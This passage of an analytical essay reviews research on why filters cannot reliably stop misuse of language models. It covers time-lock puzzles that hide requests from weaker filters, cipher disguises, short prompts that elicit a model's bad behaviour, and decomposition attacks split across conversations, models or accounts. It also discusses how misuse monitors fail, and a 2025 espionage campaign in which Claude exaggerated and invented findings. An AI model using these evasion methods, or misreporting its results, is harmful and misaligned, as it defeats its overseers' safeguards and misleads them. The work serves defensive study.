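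Language models write code, so a filter that had to recognise every harmful program would face this problem. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, and that attackers may be unable to find the undecidable cases reliably. But they cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the practical problem is hard too. The argument is much weaker for ordinary text, since the danger of a recipe for poison doesn't depend on whether a computation finishes.

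Even for programs, Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. It allows a checker that always answers and never accepts a harmful program, but rejects some harmless ones. Type systems work this way. A compiler for a memory-safe language accepts programs it can show follow certain rules and rejects the rest, including some that would have run without a problem.

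Schneider describes a related method called *proof-carrying code*, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a policy. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is much easier than working out the program's behaviour. For some policies, a compiler can produce the proof automatically. A developer could in principle require a language model to supply such a proof with any code it writes, and withhold code that lacks a valid one.

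The model would refuse useful programs that neither it nor the user could prove safe. Type systems also reject some valid programs, and programmers accept this partly because they can usually rewrite a rejected program. But the method works only for policies that someone can define exactly, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", which excludes policies like "this program would not help a fraudster".

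### Meaning that survives a change of form

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument does not assume unlimited memory. They consider the set Σⁿ of all strings of up to *n* tokens, and reversible transformations *g*, such as ciphers, that turn each string into another. If a text *x* is forbidden, *g*(*x*) should be forbidden too when the recipient knows how to reverse *g*, because the recipient learns the same thing from both.

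They then assume that the model can apply any transformation the user asks for, and that the filter examines only the output and doesn't know which transformation the user has in mind. Under these assumptions, they prove that

*P* = ∅ or *P* = Σⁿ.

The filter must block everything or allow everything. Suppose it permits some string *z* and forbids some string *y*. A reversible transformation turns *y* into *z*, so *z* might be *y* in disguise and the filter should have forbidden it. In the string machine, a user who swaps the two letters reads *ba* as *ab*, so a filter that must stop *ab* in every disguise must also block *ba*. Similar reasoning rules out *aa* and *bb*.

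The proof does not limit how much information the transformation itself can contain. Suppose a user has a codebook in which "hello" stands for a complete recipe for a poison. By the theorem's definition, a model that prints "hello" has revealed the recipe, even though the user needed the recipe to write the codebook. Glukhov and colleagues note that real attackers usually don't know the forbidden answer in advance, so they would need a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text normally looks like nonsense, so a filter can block it by rejecting unreadable text.

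Refusing unreadable text also blocks legitimate requests for encoded files, cryptography exercises or text in a language that the filter handles badly. This probably matters little to someone who wants help with a letter and more to a programmer. Refusing unreadable text also doesn't guarantee that every disguised text is stopped, since some are readable.

Glukhov and colleagues propose *prompt templates* as a way to get a guarantee. The developer approves a short list of sentences with blanks, the model chooses a sentence from the list, and ordinary software handles the blanks. Someone can check every template before the system is used. This might work reasonably well for an assistant that only schedules meetings and sorts email. But if both the requests and the answers have to come from such lists, a lookup table could replace the model. A general-purpose assistant restricted in this way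 would have to refuse nearly everything people use it for.

Glukhov and colleagues say that the theorem's strict result does not cover filters that consider the prompt and the output together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. This is a major exception, because users normally have to tell a model which transformation to apply, and a filter that sees the prompt can read that instruction. The researchers expect such filters to remain vulnerable to undecidable cases and to users who collect harmless pieces in separate conversations.

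The assumption that a model can apply any transformation was also far from true when they wrote. In a small demonstration, GPT-4-turbo produced harmful text in a well-known cipher. Versions of GPT-3.5 did not recognise the text as harmful, but GPT-4 did. After a slight change to the cipher, GPT-4-turbo wrote nonsense. Zhu and colleagues' later results suggest that stronger models handle disguised text much better, but a filter built from a stronger model should also be better at reading it. Defence is harder when the filter is much weaker than the model it guards.

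### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), revised as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), studies harmful requests hidden inside prompts that read like ordinary ones. A filter therefore cannot catch these requests by refusing unreadable prompts.

Their proof depends on *time-lock puzzles*, which cryptographers introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future. Anyone can seal a message quickly, but opening it takes a fixed amount of computation. One such puzzle asks for the value of

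*r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*,

where *n* is the product of two large primes. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use a shortcut. Everyone else apparently has to start from *r* and square *t* times in a row. Extra computers do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

The main theorem states that for any source *G* of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model *M*′ and a second source, *G*′, whose prompts can make *M*′ produce harmful output. It also states that no filter that runs much faster than *M*′ can distinguish these prompts from the innocent ones from *G*.

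Writing an ordinary sentence involves many arbitrary choices, and these choices can carry a hidden message. *G*′ uses them to carry a request sealed in a time-lock puzzle, which looks random to anyone who cannot open it. *M*′ has time to open the puzzle and answer the request, but the filter does not have time to open it and so cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

#### How realistic the assumptions are

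The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the model has far more computing power than the filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues consider this realistic because large filters are slow and expensive. They cite Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, as much smaller than models such as GPT-5.

The most questionable assumption is the model *M*′, which the researchers designed to look for hidden puzzles in its prompts and follow any instructions it finds in them. They acknowledge that this behaviour may seem contrived, but reply that an outside body without access to a company's weights would need a filter that works for every model, so a single model like *M*′ is enough to defeat it. They also point out that weaknesses that seemed artificial have mattered before. In 2016, thieves stole over $60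 million from contracts on the Ethereum network through a flaw previously regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The researchers also report that a later attack inspired by their idea succeeded against several companies' production models.

These replies are stronger when a regulator distrusts a company than when a company filters its own model. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce the exact decoding routine that *M*′ contains. Without it, an attacker would usually have to explain the decoding in the prompt, and the filter could refuse prompts that ask for long or obscure decoding. It would also refuse some harmless prompts from puzzle enthusiasts and students of cryptography.

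The 2025 version includes variants in which the model shares a secret key with attackers or publishes a key they can use. These variants hold against any filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, any practical filter), including one more powerful than the model, but they require a model that actively cooperates with the attackers.

#### Output filters

*M*′ answers the hidden request in plain language, so a filter on the answer might still catch it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about output filters. For any model *M*, they construct a second model of similar speed and a measure of harm under which the second model's answers to harmful prompts count as harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish these answers from ordinary answers by *M*, even one that runs longer than the model.

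In this proof, the model hides a time-lock puzzle in its answer, and the measure of harm depends on what is inside the puzzle. The measure represents what eventually happens in the world when someone acts on the answer, rather than a program that anyone runs. The researchers acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise. They are thinking of cases such as a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients, where the harm may not be apparent until someone carries out the plan.

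This is a difficulty for anyone who relies on a filter to vet complex advice. It matters much less when a novice wants clear instructions for a weapon, because the filter can read whatever the novice can read. To use a hidden answer, the novice would have to solve the puzzle, which in the proof takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the model's running time. An easier puzzle might still favour an attacker, who has to solve only one, while the provider would have to check every user's answers.

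#### Filters that rewrite the prompt

A filter could also rewrite every prompt to try to destroy anything hidden in it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that if a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a hidden request can survive them too. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies text as the work of a particular model.

The result does not cover more thorough rewriting, and the researchers note that no current technique produces watermarks that withstand every kind of edit. Thorough rewriting would spoil many useful answers, even though no one would be refused outright. For example, proofreading a contract or debugging a program requires the model to read the exact text.

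### Whether judgment has to be part of the model

In 2025, Ball, Gluch and colleagues concluded from these theorems that people cannot make an AI system safe by separating its intelligence from its judgment. A filter much weaker than the model will miss requests that the model understands. A filter as capable as the model is itself a powerful AI system, and someone has to make sure it is safe. If that is possible, the researchers suggest using that system in place of the untrusted one.

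They are arguing partly against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could monitor AI agents that do. They take the theorem on output filters to suggest that even a more powerful monitor could miss some dangerous outputs. They add that carrying out an action is sometimes the only way to learn how harmful it is, so a good judge may need to be able to act.

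The theorems support the claim about weak filters, but they do not prove the rest of the argument. A filter as powerful as the model would have time to solve the puzzle in the main theorem. People might also have good reason to trust a system that only labels text more than one that can send email and run programs. And the proofs do not show that a model with built-in judgment would use it well. The models that Yong and Bach tested usually recognised harmful requests and answered them anyway.

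The 2026 version drops the claim about judgment from its title and abstract. It concludes that filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's, along with access to the model's architecture and weights. Anthropic's linear probe suggests that a filter with access to the model's internals can work without comparable computing resources, since the probe reads the model's activations with very little extra computation. Even the contrived *M*′ has to unseal a hidden request before it can answer, so a check on its internal activity might find the request there. The theorems about external filters do not rule out such a check.

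### Rare behaviour and longer prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about the model itself, without a filter. They assume that every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour. They then describe the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

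Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the user writes anything. Safety training makes α small. The theorem requires α to be above zero and sets two further conditions:

- Whatever the prompt, the average score of P₋ is no higher than some negative number γ.
- However long the text already is, the next sentence from P₋ remains distinguishable from what P₊ would write. The expected logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities has to stay above some positive number β.

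Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than about

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component is writing. After a prompt *s*, the odds in favour of the bad component are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*).

These odds rise when *s* is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊. Each added sentence typically multiplies them by at least e^β, which is about 150 when β is 5, so they soon become high even when α is very small.

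Suppose β is 5 and ε is 0.1. Five sentences are enough if α is one in a billion, and seven if better training reduces α to one in a trillion. Before rounding, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences to the bound. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds the same amount.

Some defences do better under this theory. If the developer places instructions to behave well before the user's text, the misleading prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's refusals become evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more to overcome them.

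Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. They could not extract a bad component from the model, so they trained a copy to show the negative side of a trait such as agreeableness and used its text as a substitute. They estimated from their measurements that about three sentences would change the original model's behaviour, and the actual number was similar. A standard set of aligning instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

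They also estimated that β was five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the version without that training. Based on this, they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

#### What the theorem leaves out

According to the abstract, a prompt can bring out any behaviour to which the model gives some probability, within the limits of the framework. One limit is that the theorem requires a consistent bad component that a prompt can strengthen. A model that ignored its context and produced one bad sentence in a million at random would have a nonzero probability of bad behaviour, but no prompt could raise it. Real models respond strongly to context, so a mixture of good and bad components is a plausible approximation for personality traits. Whether it also describes something like a willingness to give accurate instructions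 for a weapon is less clear. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, whereas useful instructions may run to many pages.

An input filter could also block the prompts used in the proof, because they are made of text typical of the bad component, and openly bad text is the easiest kind to recognise. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might also protect a model in theory. But if five or seven sentences are enough for an attack, the limit would have to be so strict that users could no longer ask the model to read a letter.

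### What would settle the matter

These theorems rule out a general-purpose filter that is always right, at least when a user can disguise text freely or the filter is much weaker than the model. They prove only that failures exist, so they give little information about how often a good filter fails. A theorem about typical attacks on models produced by ordinary training would be more relevant to practical security, but it would need a realistic account of what such training produces.

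Experiments could test some of the assumptions. If a widely used model followed requests hidden in ordinary-looking text, without any visible instructions for finding them, *M*′ would no longer seem contrived. The test should include a filter that can read both the whole exchange and the model's internal activity, because the theorems on external filters do not cover that combination.

Researchers could test Wolf and colleagues' bound by training a series of models in which the same dangerous behaviour becomes steadily rarer. Under the bound, each tenfold reduction in α should add at most a roughly constant amount of text to the shortest successful prompt, as long as β stays the same. If the prompt length grew much faster than this, or if no prompt worked once the behaviour became rare enough, one of the theorem's conditions would have failed for that behaviour.

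For conservative filters, researchers should measure the share of ordinary requests refused by a filter that provably blocks a defined class of outputs. The low refusal rate of Anthropic's final system doesn't indicate that share, because the system offers no such proof. The share will probably vary a great deal between uses. A company could restrict an email assistant to approved templates and lose little, but the same restriction would make a research assistant almost useless.

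## Harm assembled from separate harmless answers

Every check on a model covers a limited amount of text. An exchange classifier covers one prompt and its answer, a model's refusal depends on one conversation, and an account review covers one customer. *Decomposition* means splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless and requesting them separately. The harm arises only when someone combines the answers, possibly on a computer that the model's provider cannot inspect.

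### Rebuilding a forbidden text from permitted ones

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, an earlier version of their paper on the limits of filters, treat a complex text as a set of simpler expressions and a structure that arranges them:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ).

Here *w* is a forbidden text, each *e* is a permitted piece and *S* is the structure. A filter can guarantee that every string it releases is permitted. But if a user requests each piece in a separate conversation, the filter has neither the other pieces nor *S*. The researchers compare this to a plot by Isaac Asimov, in which several robots each do something apparently innocent and together poison a person.

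Even a filter that permits only two different answers releases one bit of information per question, so a user can recover any text by asking enough questions. This assumes that the model can follow elaborate instructions about an answer it is not allowed to give, and that no input filter blocks those instructions.

The argument applies even to filters that only look for particular words. But as with the codebook, the attacker may need to know the answer already. Anyone who can arrange the letters of the alphabet into a recipe for poison already knows the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the practical risk has to be judged case by case. It depends on how much of the dangerous knowledge is in the pieces and how much is in *S*.

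### Harm measured as information gained

Labelling each answer permitted or forbidden does not show how close several permitted answers bring someone to a forbidden one. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures what the attacker learns. It defines an *inferential adversary* as someone who wants to work out a forbidden answer and does not need the model to state it.

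Suppose the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of *p*₀ before questioning the model and *p*₁ afterwards. The leakage is

*p*₁ × log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

With natural logarithms, a rise in the attacker's confidence from 10% to 90% scores 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but only the first leaves the attacker nearly certain.

They tested this on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. A small model sent prompts to a larger one, with a filter on both prompts and answers. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, decomposition leaked 0.95 on average in biology, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. With Llama 8B, the figures were 0.59 and 0.28. Decomposition also leaked more in chemistry, although the difference for Mistral could easily be due to chance. Each attack typically took six exchanges,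 of which the filter flagged an average of 0.03 to 0.34 under decomposition and 0.13 to 2.07 under the jailbreak.

The framework also gives a limit on total leakage. If a defence keeps the expected leakage from any one answer below ε, then *k* answers leak at most

*k*ε + *J*,

where *J* is what the answers reveal jointly beyond what they reveal separately. *J* can matter a great deal, as with the two components that leaked a secret bit only once they were connected. *J* disappears if the answers are statistically independent given what the attacker already believes.

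One simple defence meets the limit by releasing the model's answer with probability *t* and returning a blank otherwise. The researchers set *t* to ε divided by the most that any unprotected answer could leak. Suppose an unprotected answer could leak at most 0.5, *J* is zero, and the provider wants 100 answers to leak no more than 1 in total. Then ε is 0.01 and *t* is 2%, so an honest user who asks about a protected topic gets an answer one time in fifty.

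Less crude defences exist, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that keeps leakage below ε also limits what honest users can learn, especially when they want similar information to the attacker. A chemistry student would lose more than someone planning a holiday. The same trade-off exists in data privacy, where researchers add noise to published statistics so that nobody can identify individuals by combining them. Noise probably reduces a chatbot's usefulness more, because its users usually want one precise answer rather than an average over many people.

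The framework is more useful for measuring attacks than for preventing them. To guarantee the limit, a provider would need to know what every plausible attacker already knows and the worst-case leakage to each one. It would also have to cap *k*, which is difficult if attackers can open new accounts.

### A model that refuses and a model that does not

An attacker can also collect answers from different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, call a model safe for a task if it fails to accomplish the task on its own. A leading model can be safe because it refuses, and a weaker one because it lacks the ability. An attacker can still accomplish the task with both if the leading model can do the difficult part, which is harmless, and leave an easy harmful part for the weaker one.

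The researchers compared pairs of models with each model alone. They tested each single model in two ways, by asking it outright and by splitting the task between copies of it. The table shows the better of these two results for some of the pairs, from the paper's 2024 preprint.

| Task | Capable model alone | Weaker model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Claude 3 Opus, 0% | Llama 2 70B, 3.3% | 42.7% |
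| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Claude 3 Opus, 0% | Mistral 7B, 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Claude 3 Opus, 1.5% | Mixtral 8x7B, 10.8% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | DALL-E 3, 0% | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2% | 30% |

Success generally rose when either partner was more capable, but combining models did not always help. Mixtral succeeded at writing flawed code 25.3% of the time alone and 24.3% of the time with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models.

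GPT-4 graded the code, and a language model wrote the tasks, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The researchers also made little effort to jailbreak the leading models, and jailbreaking might have worked better for some tasks. But the increase from about 3% to 43% is too large for grading errors alone to explain, and the capable model contributed only harmless material. A perfect judge of its answers would have approved them, so neither output-centred training nor a better classifier would have helped. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model after release, because each new model from any company creates new combinations.

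### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case outside the laboratory. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators broke the attacks into "small, seemingly innocent tasks", according to the company (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Separate software kept track of the attack as a whole and collected the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

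The operators also falsely claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests, so the case does not show what they could have achieved through decomposition without that lie. Claude made their work harder by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them.

Anthropic eventually discovered the operation by reviewing sustained activity across sessions, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. It then spent ten days working out the operation's extent and banned accounts as it identified them.

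### Reading one user's requests together

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets a formal goal for a monitor that reads many messages, which is to intervene by the time any subset of the messages so far adds up to a harmful aim. Nobody can give the monitor a complete list of such aims, because they can't be known in advance. *Magnet* (2026) recommends tracking what a user has become able to do over many sessions, separately from what the user seems to intend. It also warns against compressing a user's history into a single dimension, because irrelevant material can hide the signal.

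Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much a user's history helps. They needed questions that guarded models refuse, weak models get wrong and strong unguarded models can answer. Starting from 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 in biology and some more in cybersecurity. They defined *misuse uplift* as

Δ = *r*_attack − *r*_weak,

where *r*_attack is the share of questions an attacker answers correctly with a strong model's help, and *r*_weak is the share the weak model answers alone.

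On the biology questions, the weak model did little better than guessing. GPT-5 nearly always refused when asked directly, so it gave the right answer only 1.3% of the time. The attacker reached 50.6% with decomposition, while the best jailbreak tested on GPT-5 reached 18.7%.

The measure of detection was *AUC*, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The history-based detectors kept a user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30, and judged them together.

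| Detector | One prompt at a time | User's history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.60 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on these attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

For comparison, the trained version of Llama Guard scored 0.89 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. The history helped the larger model much more than the smaller one, which suggests the benefit depends on how well the detector can reason about what the prompts have in common. False alarms rose considerably for every detector when harmful queries made up a small share of an attacker's traffic. The method also assumes that each attacker uses one account.

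### Comparing accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers dropped that assumption. Their monitor scores every request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together. This second step causes no noticeable delay for about 99% of traffic.

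They hid simulated attacks on security exercises in ordinary programming and web traffic, and compared the new monitor with one that read a single conversation at a time.

| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | What the monitor reads | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Related accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
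| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Related accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor blocks any harmful request in it, however late. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

Its false alarms would be a serious problem for a large service. If there were one attack for every 10,000 ordinary conversations, then at the rates in the last row the monitor would interrupt about 220 ordinary conversations for every attack it caught. It interrupted 1.47% of ordinary conversations, which is about thirty times the share of ordinary requests that Anthropic's final classifier system refused, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

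Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same text under different accounts. A jailbreak that many people share may therefore stop working sooner, so attackers get fewer uses out of it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues concede that an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still get through.

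### When a provider cannot link the accounts

Suppose three unconnected programmers each ask a model for a different ordinary function. Now suppose one person requests the same three functions from three accounts and combines them into something harmful. If the provider cannot link the accounts and receives identical text in the same order, any monitor must treat both cases the same way. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better analysis of the requests and answers cannot solve this, because the text does not show who will combine the answers.

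Their theorem also gives the cost of blocking anyway. A monitor can stop a task by blocking just one of the pieces it needs, but honest users ask for those pieces too. If the attacker tries each piece once, and the monitor cannot tell those requests from matching honest ones, the lowest achievable success rate on the worst-protected task is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

*B* is the expected number of honest requests the monitor blocks, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task. One test used 91 tasks made of 365 pieces, with one honest request for each piece. Stopping every task meant blocking one honest request per task, so *D* was 91, or 25% of the honest requests.

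Monitoring works better if honest users have established accounts and attackers have to use new ones. In the most favourable arrangement, a monitor could stop every attack that tried each piece only once by blocking about 0.8% of matching honest requests. But the attacker's success rate rose to 37% with two attempts per piece and to 92% with sixteen.

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, including adaptations of several published monitors. They allowed each to block at most 1% of matching honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, the best practical monitor, which assessed each request alongside a running summary of earlier ones, let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On unfamiliar kinds of task, it cut success to 2.5% but blocked 65% of matching honest requests. A hypothetical monitor given information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack and blocked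 no honest requests.

These results look much worse than those in *Stateful Online Monitoring* mainly because the two papers tested their monitors on different ordinary traffic. That paper's monitor had to find security attacks among mostly unrelated work. Sun and colleagues included thousands of honest requests for the same functions the attacker needed. When they reduced these to one honest request per attack request, only 40% of attacks succeeded against the running-summary monitor on the first attempt, though 84% succeeded within five. So monitoring should work better for unusual activities than for common ones such as programming. Public data does not show how often honest users request the pieces of a real attack.

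### The cost to privacy

Better evidence about who is behind an account would help. Sun and colleagues list possible sources, including payment, reputation, privacy-preserving credentials and reliable links between accounts, and note that such measures reduce access and privacy. Their error rates count blocked requests but not what honest users lose when a provider watches them more closely.

Some of that loss follows from how the monitors work. A monitor that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts stores the questions people may least want kept, such as those about poisons, drugs or weapons, though most people who ask them will have innocent reasons. Comparing accounts extends this to strangers who happen to ask similar questions. Requiring proof of identity would also exclude people who have no documents or who need anonymity. Credentials that prove someone has only one account without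 revealing their name could reduce these problems, but someone would have to issue them and stop people from buying or borrowing them.

Even a provider that knew who all its customers were would see only its own traffic. An attacker can get some pieces from a competing provider and others from an open-weight model run at home. To follow the whole task, companies would have to share records of what their users ask, and even then they would have no record of what was asked of the model at home.

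### What the attacker still has to supply

If a model refuses a task as a whole but answers questions about its parts, an attacker has to know what to ask and how to combine the answers. That requirement should stop people who have a harmful aim but no plan, but it is becoming a weaker safeguard because models can plan too. In the experiments by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved none of a set of difficult security exercises alone, but solved 37–40% when it directed copies of the stronger GPT-5.2 that were not given the overall aim. In the espionage campaign, Claude divided the attacks into tasks, so the operators did not have to do all the planning.

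Security work may be unusually favourable for attackers, because they can test a program by running it. A laboratory procedure may fail after weeks for no obvious reason, so a novice's difficulty in spotting wrong answers matters more there. The biology results are less informative about this, since a multiple-choice question already contains the right answer. They also suggest that decomposition loses some accuracy. The researchers kept only questions on which several strong unguarded models agreed and treated the agreed answers as correct, so those models would score 100%. Decomposition with GPT-5 reached about half that, including some lucky guesses. On harmless questions that a strong model would answer anyway, splitting the question also gave worse results than asking it directly.

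In real cases, it is rarely clear whether the model's answers made a difference. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite the man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT separate questions about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks, but had not asked directly how to build a bomb. He might have found the same information with a search engine.

A controlled trial with people could measure the remaining uplift. Researchers would choose a difficult but harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one, and would not give participants a plan. One group would use search engines and an open-weight model. Another would also have a leading model with instructions to refuse the task as a whole but answer ordinary questions about its parts. A third would have the same leading model without those instructions. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are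 the shares of each group that complete the task, the share of the leading model's uplift that survives its refusals is

(*r*₂ − *r*₁)/(*r*₃ − *r*₁).

A value near 0 would mean that having to plan and assemble the work is a strong safeguard, and a value near 1 would mean that refusing the whole task achieves little. The first group matters because Δ compares the attacker only with a weak model and so doesn't account for what a search would have supplied. Researchers should report results for novices and experts separately, since experts can plan for themselves but may need less help. They could also repeat the second condition with a monitor running and count how many participants it stops before they finish.

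## Whether a model's abilities and knowledge decide the outcome

An attacker who splits up a task still needs a model that can do the difficult parts. Better models can do more of those parts, but they may also be better at recognising what the parts are for, so it is unclear whether progress favours the attacker or the defender. Combining a model's permitted operations may also fail if the model never learned the facts that the harmful task requires.

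### How ability can help either side

An attacker who disguises a request depends on the model to undo the disguise. Researchers reported at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, that stronger models were more vulnerable to one class of encoded request. Zhu and colleagues also found that stronger models lose less accuracy under attack. Stronger models make fewer mistakes over long chains of steps, too.

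The same ability could make a model better at judging requests. If it can decode a request, it can also recognise the request's purpose, provided its safety training carries over to disguised text. But a separate classifier may not be able to decode the same requests. AISI gives the example of an attacker who converses with a model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. Improving the model without improving the monitor could therefore make the system easier to attack.

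AISI found a weak relationship between general ability, as measured by GPQA, and resistance to attack. Ability may make little difference, or it may help attackers and defenders about equally. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an example of a capable model without much defence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and its US counterpart tested the model, it was the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, and its safeguards did not block any of this work.

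### Gains in the model and gains in its filters

A company can make its product harder to jailbreak by improving the model, the classifiers around it, or both. OpenAI has done both in its recent releases. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in about six hours, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including requests in long agent tasks. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly strengthened the system around the model, for instance by adding classifiers that read the model's activations.

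With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, more of the improvement came from the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar tests run without the production classifiers. OpenAI had other models write the attacks to break earlier GPT models, so the comparison probably exaggerates Astra's advantage. But half of the attacks came from a model OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, and Astra also did better against unfamiliar attackers who adapted over several turns. OpenAI credits new robustness training for the improvement. Since Astra is also much more capable than its predecessor, these results don't show whether its greater ability also contributed.

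OpenAI also used conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal a harmful intention that usually no single message does. Astra improved on every set. Recognising such an intention is close to judging what the steps achieve together, although people in distress differ from attackers who deliberately hide a technical task.

Anthropic's releases make it easier to separate the effect of a model's abilities from that of its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that the two are the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Because the new model was better at hacking, the company set Fable's classifiers to leave a wider safety margin, which also blocks some harmless work. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable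 5.1. The standard tests cover much more than jailbreaks, but their mixed results show that a more capable model is not automatically safer in every respect.

In a controlled experiment, researchers would train models of several sizes on the same data with the same safety training, then attack each one with no classifier, with a small fixed classifier, and with a classifier that grows with the model. The attacks should include harmful tasks spread over several innocent-looking steps. If greater ability mainly makes a model better at judging requests, attacks on the models without a classifier should succeed less often as size increases. If attacks succeed more often as size increases only when the classifier stays small, the problem is the gap in ability between the model and the classifier.

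The researchers would also need to measure how much of the model's ability remains after a successful attack. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* is the share of the model's normal ability that remains, an attacker gets *s* × *q* of that ability per attempt on average. Suppose a larger model lowers *s* from 10% to 5% but raises *q* from 40% to 90%. The product rises from 0.040 to 0.045, so the attacker gains slightly even though the model refuses more often.

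### What composition cannot supply

Without the letter *b*, no sequence of operations could have made the string machine print *ab*. For a language model, let *M* be the facts it has learned and *U* the facts the user supplies, including search results. Let *D*(*X*) be everything the model can work out from a set of facts *X*. A task that requires the facts *H* is possible only if

*H* ⊆ *D*(*M* ∪ *U*).

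Composition lets an attacker reach anything in *D*(*M* ∪ *U*), including things the model would refuse to provide all at once, but nothing outside it. Removing *H* from *M* can therefore block every chain that needs those facts, including ones nobody has thought of. The protection fails if the user can supply those facts or the model can work them out from what remains.

How much a model can work out depends on the kind of fact. A flaw in a program follows from the program's code, so a model can in principle deduce it, but no model can deduce a stranger's phone number or a laboratory measurement that theory does not predict. OpenAI says Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Developers can remove material about similar flaws from training data, but there is nothing to remove about a flaw that nobody has written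 about yet.

Agents can also gather missing facts by searching or experimenting. Running a program to see whether it crashes takes seconds, whereas a biological experiment needs materials, equipment and someone to carry it out. Removing knowledge from a model should therefore protect for longer in biology than in hacking, at least for facts that are hard to find online.

### Models that never learned about biological threats

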